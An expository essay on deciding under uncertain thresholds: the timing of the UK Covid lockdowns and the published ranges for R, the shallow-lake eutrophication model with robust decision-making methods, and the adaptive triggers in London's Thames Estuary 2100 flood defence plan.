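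According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, it was clear by 13 March that there were several times as many cases as officials had estimated, and that the health service risked collapse. The government advised people to isolate and keep their distance on 16 March and imposed a lockdown on 23 March. In a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson put the doubling time in mid-March at 3.7 to 4.2 days. At that rate, a week's delay multiplies infections by 3.2 to 3.7.

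Heather Hallett, the inquiry's chair, published her findings on these decisions in *Module 2 Report* in November 2025. She summed up the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 "a lost month". She concluded that by late March ministers had no choice but to impose a lockdown, because their own delays had removed the alternatives. In her view, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if they had introduced the measures of 16 March earlier. She also criticised them for having no plan for starting or ending a lockdown.

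Hallett's most quoted finding is that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, or 48% of the total. The figure matches an estimate in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, which has a 95% interval of about 10,000 to 33,000. In the same model, a lockdown one week later leads to 84,000 more deaths. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* starts both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier, and finds 34,000 fewer deaths and 35 days in lockdown instead of 69.

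### Objections to the modelling

*Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports an analysis by Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, who object that the inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact. Their criticism of the presentation is fair, because Hallett's statement gives one number where the modellers gave a threefold range. The direction of the result is harder to dispute. If infections doubled every four days, any measures that ended the growth a week earlier would have cut infections by around 70%, so a 48% cut in deaths is not an excessive estimate.

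A more specific objection is that the lockdown may not have been what ended the growth. The statistician Simon Wood inferred from daily deaths that infections had probably begun to fall before 23 March, which would mean R was already below 1 under the voluntary measures. Imposing only the lockdown earlier would then have saved fewer lives than the Imperial model implies, and introducing the milder measures earlier would have achieved much of the benefit. Ferguson and colleagues had also expected people to change their behaviour without orders. This dispute bears on whether Britain needed a lockdown, but both sides imply that acting earlier would have saved lives.

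Critics of Report 9 also pointed out that far fewer than 510,000 people died in the first wave. That figure was a projection in the sense von Foerster and his co-authors used, because it depended on an assumption, that there would be no response at all, which the response made false. On 25 March Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths were now unlikely to exceed 20,000, and some commentators took this as a retraction. Truth or Fiction (2020) traced that claim to a news report in which he based the lower figure on the restrictions then in force. Criticism of the lower figure is better founded, because about 48,600 people had died in England alone by July.

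Others doubted the quality of the computer code. The Imperial team released files for rerunning it, and an independent check certified that they reproduce the published tables (Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, *CovidSim Report 9*). The check addresses the suspicion that faulty code had produced arbitrary numbers, but it does not test whether people would comply with restrictions as the modellers assumed.

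Ferguson complained to the inquiry that the government's advisers were sometimes too cautious, waiting for several independent groups to produce comparable estimates. His group published an estimate of the share of infected people who die on 11 February, but the official modelling committee did not report a consensus figure until after 1 March. An epidemic that doubles every four days grows more than twentyfold in that time.

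### A range built from many models

The committee, known as SPI-M-O, advised the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advised ministers. From May 2020 the government published its range for R, usually every week. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) took over the work in 2021, and UKHSA's *Reproduction number (R) and growth rate* (2021) describes how the agency produced the range. About ten groups submitted estimates. Some simulated transmission between age groups, and others inferred R directly from the rise and fall of cases. Their data included deaths, hospital admissions, tests and surveys.

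Statisticians combined the estimates with a random-effects meta-analysis, a method that treats disagreement between models as a further source of uncertainty. They weighted the models equally so that a group did not lose influence by reporting a wide margin of error. They then rounded the lower end of the combined interval down and the upper end up, both to one decimal place. An interval from 0.98 to 1.02 would appear as 0.9 to 1.1, five times as wide. One from 0.91 to 0.99, which lies wholly below one, would appear as 0.9 to 1.0.

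Ranges close to 1 were common. Ackland, Ackland and colleagues (2022), in *Fitting the reproduction number from UK coronavirus case data*, set out to explain why the UK's R stayed close to 1. One plausible reason is that people and governments take more precautions when infections rise and fewer when infections fall, which pushes R back towards 1 from either side.

The next table shows four ranges alongside what the government did in England. The figures for 2020 cover the whole UK and come from SPI-M-O statements that the inquiry released in 2025. Those for 2021 cover England and come from archived versions of the government's web page.

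| Date | Range for R | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2020 | 1.3–1.5 | local restrictions, then a national lockdown on 5 November |
| Late November 2020 | 0.9–1.0 | lockdown ended on 2 December, with plans to relax further at Christmas |
| 28 May 2021 | 1.0–1.1 | last stage of reopening postponed by four weeks |
| 10 December 2021 | 0.9–1.1 | some restrictions already reintroduced |

In the autumn of 2020, SPI-M-O told officials that R was "almost certainly above 1". The government still waited, so clear evidence about the threshold was not enough to produce a decision. Hallett found that a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October might have made the November lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

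By late November, SPI-M-O estimated that R was between 0.9 and 1.0, and about 633,000 people in England had the virus. At an R of 0.95, infections take about three months to halve, and England had reached that value only under lockdown. It could therefore barely relax restrictions, even though a headline that R was probably below 1 would have sounded reassuring. The more transmissible Alpha variant was also spreading in Kent. Cases rose quickly in December, and a third lockdown began in January.

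*The R value and growth rate* (2021) gave a range for R on 28 May 2021 that again touched 1, as the Delta variant spread. This time the government delayed reopening while it vaccinated more people, and Hallett counts the handling of that reopening among the lessons governments had learned. Each week of waiting reduced the harm that a given number of infections would do, and a government could see that without knowing whether R was above or below 1.

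The December 2021 range, from UKHSA's *The R value and growth rate* (2021), was already out of date when it appeared. Hospital data take up to three weeks to reflect a change in transmission, and Omicron cases were then doubling every two or three days. Ministers had announced new restrictions two days earlier because of Omicron's growth, which the national range barely showed. Ackland and colleagues found that public case counts could give estimates comparable to the official ones two weeks sooner, though these counts also depend on how many people take tests.

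### Growth rates, averages and small numbers

From June 2020 the government also published the epidemic's growth rate, the percentage by which new infections rise or fall each day. The growth rate is positive when R is above 1 and negative when it is below, so it cannot resolve doubt about which side of 1 R is on. But it shows how fast infections are changing, which R alone does not. At an R of 1.3, infections double in about 17 days if the generation time is 6.5 days, and in nine if it is 3.5. Analysts can also estimate the growth rate from counts alone, whereas to calculate R they must assume a generation time. In its review of UK estimates, the Royal Society concluded that R and the growth rate measure different aspects of an epidemic.

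Both can mislead when they average over places. Suppose a region with 90% of a country's infections has an R of 0.8, and a region with the other 10% has an R of 1.3. The national average is 0.85, and total infections fall for almost four weeks. Then growth in the second region outweighs the decline in the first, and by the tenth generation infections are almost 50% higher than at the start, although R never changed in either region. A national average can conceal the growth of a new variant in the same way, as it did with Alpha. In 2021 the government stopped publishing a UK-wide figure, saying it had become less meaningful as the four nations managed the epidemic separately.

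When there are few cases, estimates of R are unreliable even for a single place. If people differ in infectiousness as much as Ferguson and colleagues assumed, 100 infected people with a true R of 0.9 could easily infect as few as 50 others or as many as 130. UKHSA therefore scored each estimate's reliability from 0 to 3, and published low-scoring estimates with a warning that they were not robust enough to guide policy on their own. When Northern Ireland's range for R was 0.7 to 1.1, officials there said that the number of positive tests a day would probably matter more than R once transmission was very low (Ballymoney Bubble, *‘R’ valve range rises*).

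### Whether a range costs trust

Advisers often fear that people will stop believing them if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this question with 5,780 participants. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a central estimate, some also saw a numerical range, and some read, instead of a range, that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement.

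The next table pools the first four experiments and shows effects relative to presenting no uncertainty, in standard deviations. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.

| | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The fifth experiment ran on the BBC News website in October 2019. Its 1,531 participants read that unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%, and some of them also saw a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the figure seem slightly less certain (0.19 standard deviations) and had no detectable effect on trust. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test with Covid statistics and 10,519 people in several countries (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, 2021). Ranges slightly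 lowered trust in the numbers but not in their source.

These results are good evidence that an official can publish a range without losing much trust. They are weaker evidence about ranges that cross a threshold. The BBC range included 3.8%, so unemployment might not have risen, but the researchers did not ask whether readers had noticed. In another experiment, halving or doubling the width of a range made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. A reader may accept "0.9 to 1.1" as honest and still miss that it covers both a shrinking epidemic and a growing one. UKHSA's public wording helped by expressing the range in numbers of people. For 0.9 to 1.1, the wording would be that every ten people infected will on average infect between nine and eleven others.

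### Unwarranted certainty and ambiguous words

The economist Charles Manski has argued since 2011 that policy analysts routinely claim more certainty than their evidence supports. His standard example is the US Congressional Budget Office, which predicts the cost of each major bill as a single figure. In March 2010 it estimated that health care reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. That was a small difference between much larger costs and savings, all uncertain, so modest errors could have turned the reduction into an increase. Manski wants the office to publish a range. Legislators tend to dislike ranges, and one that includes zero lets each party quote the end it prefers, but readers given a single figure can't see that the evidence might support either a reduction or an increase.

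Manski also criticises "dueling certitudes", in which rival analysts make different assumptions and give exact but conflicting answers. The UK's combined range largely avoided this, but it could not correct errors that the models shared, such as those caused by using three-week-old data.

Officials who use words instead of numbers run a different risk, that people will interpret the same words differently. In 1951 US intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped lead the work, meant odds of about 65%, but a State Department official told him he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

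British government analysts now use a scale that defines such terms numerically, with "realistic possibility" covering roughly 40% to 50% and "likely" covering 55% to 75%. The scale removes much of the ambiguity that Kent found, but it exaggerates small differences around one half. In Tadepalli's model of AI progress, efficiency returns exceed 1 in 56% of draws and an explosion occurs in 49%. An analyst who treated those shares as probabilities would have to call returns above 1 "likely" but an explosion only a "realistic possibility".

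## Polluted lakes: choosing policies when the tipping point is unknown

A town that pollutes a lake past its tipping point may never get clear water back, whereas a government that lets R rise above 1 can bring it back down with new restrictions. The town also cannot measure the tipping point beforehand. Researchers have used this problem for more than twenty years to compare ways of choosing a policy when the threshold is uncertain, and *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) still uses it as a test case.

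### How a lake tips

Phosphorus from sewage and fertiliser feeds algae, which turn clear water murky, or eutrophic. A clear lake buries much of its phosphorus in the sediment. But rotting algae use up the oxygen in deep water, and sediment without oxygen releases phosphorus again. Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, reduced this to one equation for the phosphorus in the water, X, from one year to the next:

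Xₜ₊₁ = Xₜ + aₜ + εₜ − b·Xₜ + Xₜ^q / (1 + Xₜ^q)

The town chooses aₜ, the pollution it allows, but cannot control the natural inflow εₜ. The lake loses a fraction b of its phosphorus each year. The last term is the phosphorus recycled from the sediment, which is negligible in clean water, rises steeply as phosphorus builds up, and then levels off. The exponent q sets the steepness of this S-shaped curve.

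With no inflow, the tipping point is the level at which recycling exactly replaces what the lake loses. For q = 2 this means b(1 + X²) = X, and the smaller solution is:

X = (1 − √(1 − 4b²)) / (2b)

Below this level the lake cleans itself, but above it phosphorus settles at the larger solution and the water stays murky. If b is above 0.5, the expression under the root is negative and there is no tipping point, so the lake always recovers once inflow stops. In the table, recovery means that X falls from 2 to 0.5 with no inflow.

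| b | Tipping point with no inflow | Largest steady inflow a clear lake can take | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.023 | never |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.042 | never |
| 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.065 | never |
| 0.51 | none | 0.070 | about 50 years |
| 0.60 | none | 0.102 | 10 years |

A difference of 0.02 in b can therefore determine whether the damage is permanent. Waiting would not quickly show which case holds. After ten years without pollution, phosphorus falls from 2 to 1.21 if b is 0.51 and to 1.35 if b is 0.49, a difference that a few wet years could hide.

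The third column barely changes between those two rows. A town whose lake is still clear needs a rough idea of how much pollution the lake can take. Whether b is above or below 0.5 hardly affects that estimate, but it matters a great deal once the lake has tipped.

Carpenter and his co-authors call a lake hysteretic if it recovers only after extreme cuts in pollution. With b at 0.52, for example, a clear lake tips when steady inflow exceeds 0.074, but a murky one clears only when inflow falls below 0.020. The town would have to cut pollution by almost three quarters to undo the effect of a small excess.

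Real lakes can behave like this. At Shagawa Lake in Minnesota, a treatment plant built in 1973 cut phosphorus from outside sources by 80%. According to a case record from the Resilience Alliance, the deep water still lacked oxygen in 1981 because the sediment kept supplying phosphorus. Eight years is too short to show that the damage was permanent, because a lake just above the threshold would also look stuck for that long. The equation also leaves out the surrounding land. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* reports Carpenter's later finding that phosphorus stored in over-fertilised soils can keep washing into a lake for centuries. Even with the correct value of b, then, the equation's forecast could be too optimistic.

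### Four rules and four different choices

Suppose the town can choose among four policies and the lake's tipping point may be low, medium or high. The payoffs are invented. Heavy development is worth 110, moderate development 60 and light development 20, and tipping the lake subtracts 150. Heavy development tips the lake unless the tipping point is high, and moderate development tips it only if the tipping point is low. The fourth policy combines moderate development with a treatment works, which always protects the lake. The works costs 15, plus 35 to run at full capacity if the tipping point is low.

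| | Low | Middling | High | Expected payoff | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Futures with at least 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | −40 | −40 | 110 | 65 | −40 | 100 | 1 |
| Moderate | −90 | 60 | 60 | 45 | −90 | 110 | 2 |
| Moderate with treatment | 10 | 45 | 45 | 41.5 | 10 | 65 | 0 |
| Light | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 90 | 0 |

Expected utility multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds up the results. If the town's scientists give the three futures probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70%, heavy development wins with 65. (The table treats payoffs as utilities. A town that disliked risk would count large losses more heavily.)

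Maximin selects the policy with the best worst case, regardless of probabilities. Here that is light development, which never yields less than 20. The usual objection is that the choice would be the same even if the low tipping point had a probability of one in a million.

Light development is less attractive under minimax regret. If the tipping point is high, light development earns 20 while heavy development would have earned 110, a regret of 90. Building the treatment works has the smallest maximum regret, 65, so it is the best option under this rule.

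Satisficing means seeking a good enough result. If the town needs at least 50, moderate development succeeds in two futures out of three, more than any other policy. The rule doesn't depend on how badly a policy fails, and in the third future moderate development's payoff is −90, the worst in the table.

The rules disagree because they discard different information. Expected utility discards none, but its result depends on the probabilities. If the chance of a high tipping point falls from 70% to below 53%, and the probabilities of the other two futures stay in a ratio of one to two, the best choice switches from heavy development to the treatment works. Parties whose estimates of that chance range from 60% to 90% can therefore agree on a policy without settling the number, but not if their estimates range from 45% to 60%, because the best choice changes within that range.

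### When a cliff becomes a slope

Averaging over an uncertain threshold makes it less abrupt. If the tipping point is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9, each extra 0.06 of phosphorus in that range adds ten percentage points to the chance of tipping. The economist David Pannell concludes in *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making* (Pannell Discussions, 2012) that a manager should not act as if there were a cliff edge, because the probabilities make it "more of a hill slope". This is sound advice about how much pollution to allow, provided people accept the probabilities.

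*A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) analyses someone who draws down a stock that will collapse at some unknown level. While the stock stays above its previous minimum, that person doesn't risk a collapse and learns nothing new about where the threshold is. A town is in the same position while its lake is less polluted than it was at its past peak. The town can get evidence that the lake could take more pollution only by exceeding that peak.

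The best policy can also have a threshold when nothing is uncertain. *On the optimally controlled stochastic shallow lake* (2023) explains that some lakes have a starting pollution level, called a Skiba point, from which two strategies are equally good, one leading to a clear lake and the other to a murky one. The advice reverses at that point, but a town that starts close to it loses little by choosing the wrong strategy, because the two have nearly the same total value. Acting on the wrong side of a reversal does serious harm only where the payoffs are far apart.

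### Robust decision-making step by step

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed robust decision-making at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, around the turn of the century. In a conventional analysis, analysts first agree on probabilities and then rank the policies. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes the reverse approach, in which analysts start with proposed policies and use models to find out where they fail.

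The parties first agree on their goals, their options, the uncertainties and the model that connects them. Analysts then simulate every candidate policy in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of uncertain inputs. For each future, they record whether the policy meets its goals or how much regret it has.

The next step, scenario discovery, is to find a short description of the futures in which a policy fails. A common algorithm starts with all the futures and repeatedly trims a thin slice from one end of an input's range, choosing the slice whose removal most raises the share of failures among the rest. It stops when further trimming would leave out too many failures. If a town wants to allow a steady inflow of 0.05, scenario discovery in the simple lake model would show that the plan fails when b is below about 0.435, so the town would know to measure b.

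The parties then design policies that address the failures. These might include a treatment plant or an adaptive plan, which changes when a chosen measurement reaches a set level. The analysts test these policies too, and look for new futures in which they would fail.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early application by David Robalino and Lempert, who compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology and a mixture of both. They used a search algorithm to choose 1,611 varied combinations of inputs to represent the possible futures. The mixture did better than the tax alone if people's preferences about technology differed and adopting a technology either made it cheaper or helped others learn about it. Robalino and Lempert left probabilities until the end, when readers could see which ones mattered. They then mapped how probable such conditions, and severe climate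 damage, would have to be before the mixture was the better choice.

### Tests on the lake

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared expected utility, the precautionary principle and three versions of robustness. One version gives up some performance under the best guess to be less sensitive to assumptions, another aims for acceptable results over a wide range of futures, and the third keeps options open. All three versions led to similar strategies. They found that a robust strategy may be preferable to the optimal one when uncertainty is deep enough and the town has enough policies to choose from.

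Their lake is simpler than Carpenter's. It keeps 20% of its phosphorus each year, and recycling adds a fixed 0.25 a year once X passes the threshold. The town knows the threshold lies between 0.3 and 0.9, and its best estimate is about 0.8. The town chooses a starting level of pollution, a maximum yearly increase and a safety margin. It revises its estimate over time, but its measurements become accurate only near the threshold.

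If the town fully trusts its estimate, the best plan starts with pollution of 0.31 a year. That is safe if the threshold is 0.9, but if the threshold is 0.3, average inflow carries the lake past it in the first year. The lake then stays murky even if the town stops polluting, because recycling and natural inflow alone hold phosphorus at about 0.44. For any threshold above 0.44, the town could reverse the same mistake.

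A university exercise, ENGS 199.20's *Potential Pitfalls of Predict-Then-Act* (2025), partly reproduces the study and compares this plan with a very cautious one that starts at 0.01. The figures are total utility over 100 years, discounted at 3%.

| True threshold | Optimal plan | Cautious plan | Regret of the worse plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.3 | −311 | −17 | 293 |

If these were the only possibilities, the optimal plan would have the lower expected regret only if the odds in favour of the higher threshold were above about 37 to 1. The odds must be this high mainly because the assumed loss from a year of murky water is 10, while the assumed gain from a year of pollution at the starting level is 0.31. If the loss were smaller relative to the gain, much lower odds would be enough.

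Singh, Reed and Keller (2015), in *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, used Carpenter's equation, with b at 0.42 and q at 2, to plan over 100 years. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which improves plans by repeated variation and selection, to balance five goals: total utility, the utility of present residents, the utility of future residents, low phosphorus, and a high chance of not tipping. It produced 399 plans, none of which could do better on one goal without doing worse on another. Two more plans maximised total utility alone, one ignoring natural inflow and the other treating it as random with a mean of 0.02.

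They tested the plans against 90,000 futures, made by drawing 10,000 sequences of natural inflow from each of nine probability distributions. The distributions had means of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, with three different spreads for each mean. The plan that maximised expected utility tipped the lake before year 20 in all 30,000 futures with the highest mean. A compromise plan, chosen because it did better on its weakest goal than any other plan did on its own weakest goal, tipped the lake in only two of those futures, after year 40. But the compromise had lower expected utility, scoring 62% on a scale from the lowest among the 399 plans (0%) to the highest (100%), while the utility-maximising plan scored 104%.

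With b at 0.42, a clear lake can take a steady inflow of about 0.046. If the natural inflow is 0.02, the town can add 0.026, but if it is 0.03, the town can add only 0.016. The lake collapses because a plan that uses most of the 0.026 will exceed 0.016.

The study varied natural inflow but not b. By the same arithmetic, if b were 0.35, the lake could take only 0.032 in total, and with natural inflow at 0.03 almost any development would eventually tip it. The result of two failures in 90,000 therefore covers only uncertainty about natural inflow. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they left out uncertainty about the lake model. They also found that plans close to the compromise were only moderately robust or worse, so small changes to a robust plan can make it fragile.

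### Different measures of robustness

Whether a policy counts as robust can depend on the measure used. In the invented town, moderate development was the satisficing choice when "good enough" meant a payoff of at least 50. If "good enough" means a regret of at most 70, the treatment works is the only policy that passes in all three futures, and every other policy passes in two. If it means a payoff of at least 10, both the treatment works and light development pass in all three.

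How strict a requirement is can matter as much as what it measures. In Singh's study, the utility-maximising plan kept the lake from tipping with 98% reliability under the original distribution, but it received a robustness score of zero because the requirement was 99%. A reader who saw only the score would think the plan had failed completely. Analysts can reduce this problem by letting the parties set the requirement after they have seen what is achievable, as Singh and colleagues recommend, and by showing how the ranking changes when the requirement changes.

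Mogensen and Thorstad defend satisficing with an analogy to elections, in which each plausible set of probabilities is a voter. Choosing the policy that is best for the most voters is like plurality voting, where similar policies can split the vote. If 60% prefer a mixture of taxes and subsidies and 40% prefer a tax, the mixture wins. If there are two versions of the mixture, the tax may win by 40 to 30 to 30. Satisficing is like approval voting, in which each voter supports every acceptable option, so near-identical policies need not take votes from each other. On this view, analysts should be wary of measuring acceptability by regret, as robust decision-making often does.

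### Probabilities by the back door

A robust analysis may contain probabilities even when it is meant to avoid them. Counting the share of futures in which a policy succeeds gives every listed future equal weight. In the town's table, light, moderate and heavy development are each best in one future. If an analyst split "high" into "high" and "very high", heavy development would be best in two out of four, although nothing about the lake had changed. Singh's headline failure rate of 33% also depends on which futures were listed, because three of the nine distributions had the highest mean. If only one had, and the plan still failed in all of that distribution's futures, the rate would have been 11%.

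A Bayesian would rather state the weights openly and average over them. On climate policy, the philosopher John Broome advises using the best probabilities available, however rough, and maximising expected value. The statistician Leonard Savage argued that anyone who assigns probabilities to rival probability estimates can combine them into one. Suppose the town is evenly split between the original 10%, 20% and 70% and a more pessimistic 40%, 40% and 20%. The average is 25%, 30% and 45%, and the treatment works then has the highest expected payoff, at 36. The Bayesian reaches the same policy as minimax regret and can explain the weights behind it.

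Given this objection, the lake studies are good evidence against optimising for one confident estimate, but much weaker evidence against maximising expected utility. In both studies, the failing plan was optimal for a distribution that turned out to be too narrow or misplaced. A Bayesian who had given some weight to all nine of Singh's inflow distributions would have chosen a more careful plan.

One reply is that the evidence may be too poor to justify any single probability, even an average. On this view, analysts should hold the whole set of estimates as their opinion, without assuming that one of them is true, so a measure of how many estimates favour a policy is not a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad find this reply possible but not clearly persuasive, partly because advocates of robust decision-making often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists.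 The reply fails when analysts count futures instead of probability estimates, because exactly one future will happen.

The economist Lars Peter Hansen and his co-authors offer a different reply, in which they accept baseline probabilities but do not fully trust them. Barnett, Hansen and colleagues begin by giving 144 climate models equal weight. They then imagine an opponent who shifts weight towards the models in which the chosen policy does worst, but who faces a penalty for moving away from equal weights. The opponent can also alter the models themselves, which allows for flaws that all 144 may share. The planner picks the policy that does best against this opponent.

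In the town's table, the method scores each policy as:

−ξ · ln(Σ p · e^(−payoff/ξ))

The p's are the baseline probabilities, and ξ sets the size of the penalty. When ξ is very large, the opponent can hardly change the probabilities, and the score is close to the expected payoff. When ξ is very small, the score approaches the worst payoff, as in maximin. At ξ = 200, heavy development still scores higher, with 52 against 41 for the treatment works. At ξ = 100, it scores lower, with 38 against 41.

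The calculation also shows which probabilities would justify the caution. At ξ = 100, the opponent of heavy development cuts the chance of a high tipping point from 70% to 34%. The town is being too cautious if its scientists find 34% absurd, but heavy development is hard to defend if they find it believable. Barnett and colleagues recommend checking the probabilities in this way. They treat the degree of caution as a choice for society, so they report results for several values of ξ.

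Greater caution can lead to less action as well as more. In one climate model, greater concern about uncertainty leads the planner to invest more in clean technology research, up to a point, because a breakthrough would remove a major source of danger. Beyond that point, the planner invests less because they doubt that the research will succeed.

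## The Thames flood plan: fixing in advance what will start action

London's tidal defences take decades to replace, so the government has to choose replacements long before anyone knows how far the sea will rise. After a storm tide flooded the east coast in 1953, engineers took about 30 years to plan and build the Thames Barrier and its associated walls, according to *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008). The barrier is a row of gates across the river at Woolwich that operators close against exceptional tides. Another major change to the defences would take 20 to 30 years, according to climatecooperation.cn (2024).

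In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published a plan called Thames Estuary 2100. Its planners worked out what London would need at each water level, without trying to settle how fast the sea will rise. They also fixed in advance which observations, called triggers, should start the work.

### Ice cliffs that stand or collapse

Antarctica is the most disputed part of the sea-level forecast. Much of the ice in West Antarctica rests on rock below sea level, and floating ice shelves hold it back. In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard published a model in which meltwater from warming runs into crevasses and splits those shelves apart, leaving the glacier with a cliff at the water's edge. Ice is too weak to support a cliff much more than 100 metres above the water, so a taller one collapses. Where the ice gets thicker inland, each collapse exposes a taller cliff,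 so the retreat sustains itself once a cliff exceeds the critical height.

Including this process, marine ice-cliff instability, raised the forecast greatly. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had estimated that Antarctica would add about 4 cm to sea level by 2100 under high emissions, and probably no more than 14 cm. In DeConto and Pollard's model, Antarctica added more than a metre by 2100 and more than 15 metres by 2500.

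Later work lowered the figure for this century. In 2019 Tamsin Edwards and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 results and found that the most likely contribution by 2100 was 45 cm. They also showed that models can reproduce past changes in sea level without collapsing cliffs. DeConto's team published a revised model in 2021 that still included collapsing cliffs, and its central estimate under high emissions was 34 cm. In 2024 Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues simulated Thwaites Glacier, one of the most exposed, after the complete loss of its ice shelf. In their simulations, the glacier did not undergo runaway collapse this century because the ice sped up and thinned, which lowered the cliff.

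The dispute matters far more after 2100. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) reports projections by the Met Office and the University of Bristol that the sea around Britain will rise by 0.4 to 0.6 metres by 2100 and by 1.2 to 1.8 metres by 2300. In their "reasonable worst-case scenario", which includes unstable ice sheets, it rises by more than 15 metres by 2300.

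### What each stage of the defences can take

The planners began with the defences and turned to the forecasts afterwards. Reeder and Ranger, in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?*, offer this as a lesson for other projects. The planners estimated how much extra water each set of works could withstand and in what order London could build them. They tested the plan against an extreme scenario in which the highest water levels rise by 2.7 metres by 2100 (4.2 metres in an earlier version). Nobody expected this to happen, but the planners wanted to check that London could still cope if it did, and that no early step would block a later one.

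The table gives the current stages and deadlines from the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. The last column is a rough estimate of the sea level at which the previous stage stops being enough. The estimate comes from a smooth curve fitted to two figures in the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021): a measured rise of 3.6 mm a year from 1990 to 2018 and a projected total rise of 1.15 metres by 2100.

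| Works | Needed by | Rise since 1990 at that date |
|---|---|---|
| Raise walls downstream of the barrier, some by 30–60 cm | 2040 | 0.27 m |
| Raise some upstream walls by about 50 cm | 2050 | 0.38 m |
| Upgrade or replace the barrier, and raise downstream walls by a further 100–150 cm | 2070 | 0.64 m |
| Raise some upstream walls by a further 50 cm | 2090 | 0.96 m |
| Have a barrier with a second set of gates, and locks for ships | 2120 | 1.58 m |

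The Agency chose 1.15 metres, the highest of the official UK projections, because so much property is at risk. If the sea rises more slowly, the dates move later but the wall heights stay the same. Missing a deadline would leave the defences below the required standard, but it would not mean that they collapse. For central London, the standard is protection against a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year.

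The barrier also has a limit on how often it can close, because engineers need time to maintain it between closures. The Agency sets this limit at an average of 50 closures a year. Higher walls upstream let more tides pass safely through London, so the gates close less often.

There are seven options for 2070, ranging from upgrading the present barrier to building a new one further downstream at Long Reach or Gravesend Reach. Four have very similar balances of costs and benefits. The other three include the second set of gates and the locks, which are too expensive to justify yet, though the Agency expects London to need them by 2120 whichever option it picks now. Choosing early among the four similar options gains little, and postponing construction saves money. A new barrier would cost at least £20 billion, according to The Greenwich Wire (2026). At the British Treasury's usual discount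 rate of 3.5% a year, spending that sum ten years later saves nearly £6 billion in present value.

### Subtracting the construction time

The Agency wants the chosen option working by 2070 and allows thirty years for design, approval and construction, so it has to choose by 2040. The general rule is:

decision date = today + (limit − present level) / rate of rise − lead time

On the curve used for the table, the sea is now about 0.16 metres above its 1990 level and the barrier's limit is 0.64 metres, which leaves 0.48 metres. The next table gives the date for two average rates of rise.

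| | 11 mm a year | 16 mm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Years until the sea reaches the limit | 44 | 30 |
| Date of need | 2070 | 2056 |
| Latest decision date, with a 30-year lead time | 2040 | 2026 |
| Sea level at the decision date | 0.31 m | 0.16 m |

At the higher rate, the government would have to decide this year. At 5.5 mm a year it could wait until about 2083.

A trigger set as a sea level still depends on the forecast, as the last row shows, because the right level is the barrier's limit minus the rise that will happen during construction. Suppose the Agency starts work when the sea reaches 0.31 metres, expecting a rise of 11 mm a year, and the rate then jumps to 16 mm. The sea reaches the barrier's limit in about 21 years, nine years before the replacement is ready.

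Unstable ice would probably matter less to this decision than the argument over it suggests. In DeConto's 2021 study, if the world warms by 3°C, Antarctic ice loss jumps around 2060 and adds about 5 mm a year to sea level by 2100. Even if the full 5 mm a year began in 2060, on top of the Agency's high projection, the barrier would reach its limit only about three years sooner. The 2120 deadline would come forward by about eleven years. The state of the ice cliffs therefore has little effect on when London needs its next barrier, but more on how long that barrier will be enough. The choice is due twenty years before the jump, so the Agency cannot wait to see what the ice does, but it can choose a design to which engineers can later add gates and locks.

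### Adaptive pathways as a general method

In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues published a general method for this kind of planning, called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners list the available actions and find the conditions under which each would stop meeting its objectives, which Haasnoot's team called an adaptation tipping point. They use scenarios only afterwards, to estimate when those conditions might arrive. They then draw a map like one of an underground railway. Each line is an action that ends at its tipping point, and the stations are places to change to another line.

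Planners use the map to choose first steps that leave good options open, and they decide in advance which observations should prompt a switch to another pathway. The method combines easily with robust decision-making, because a pathway is a policy that analysts can test.

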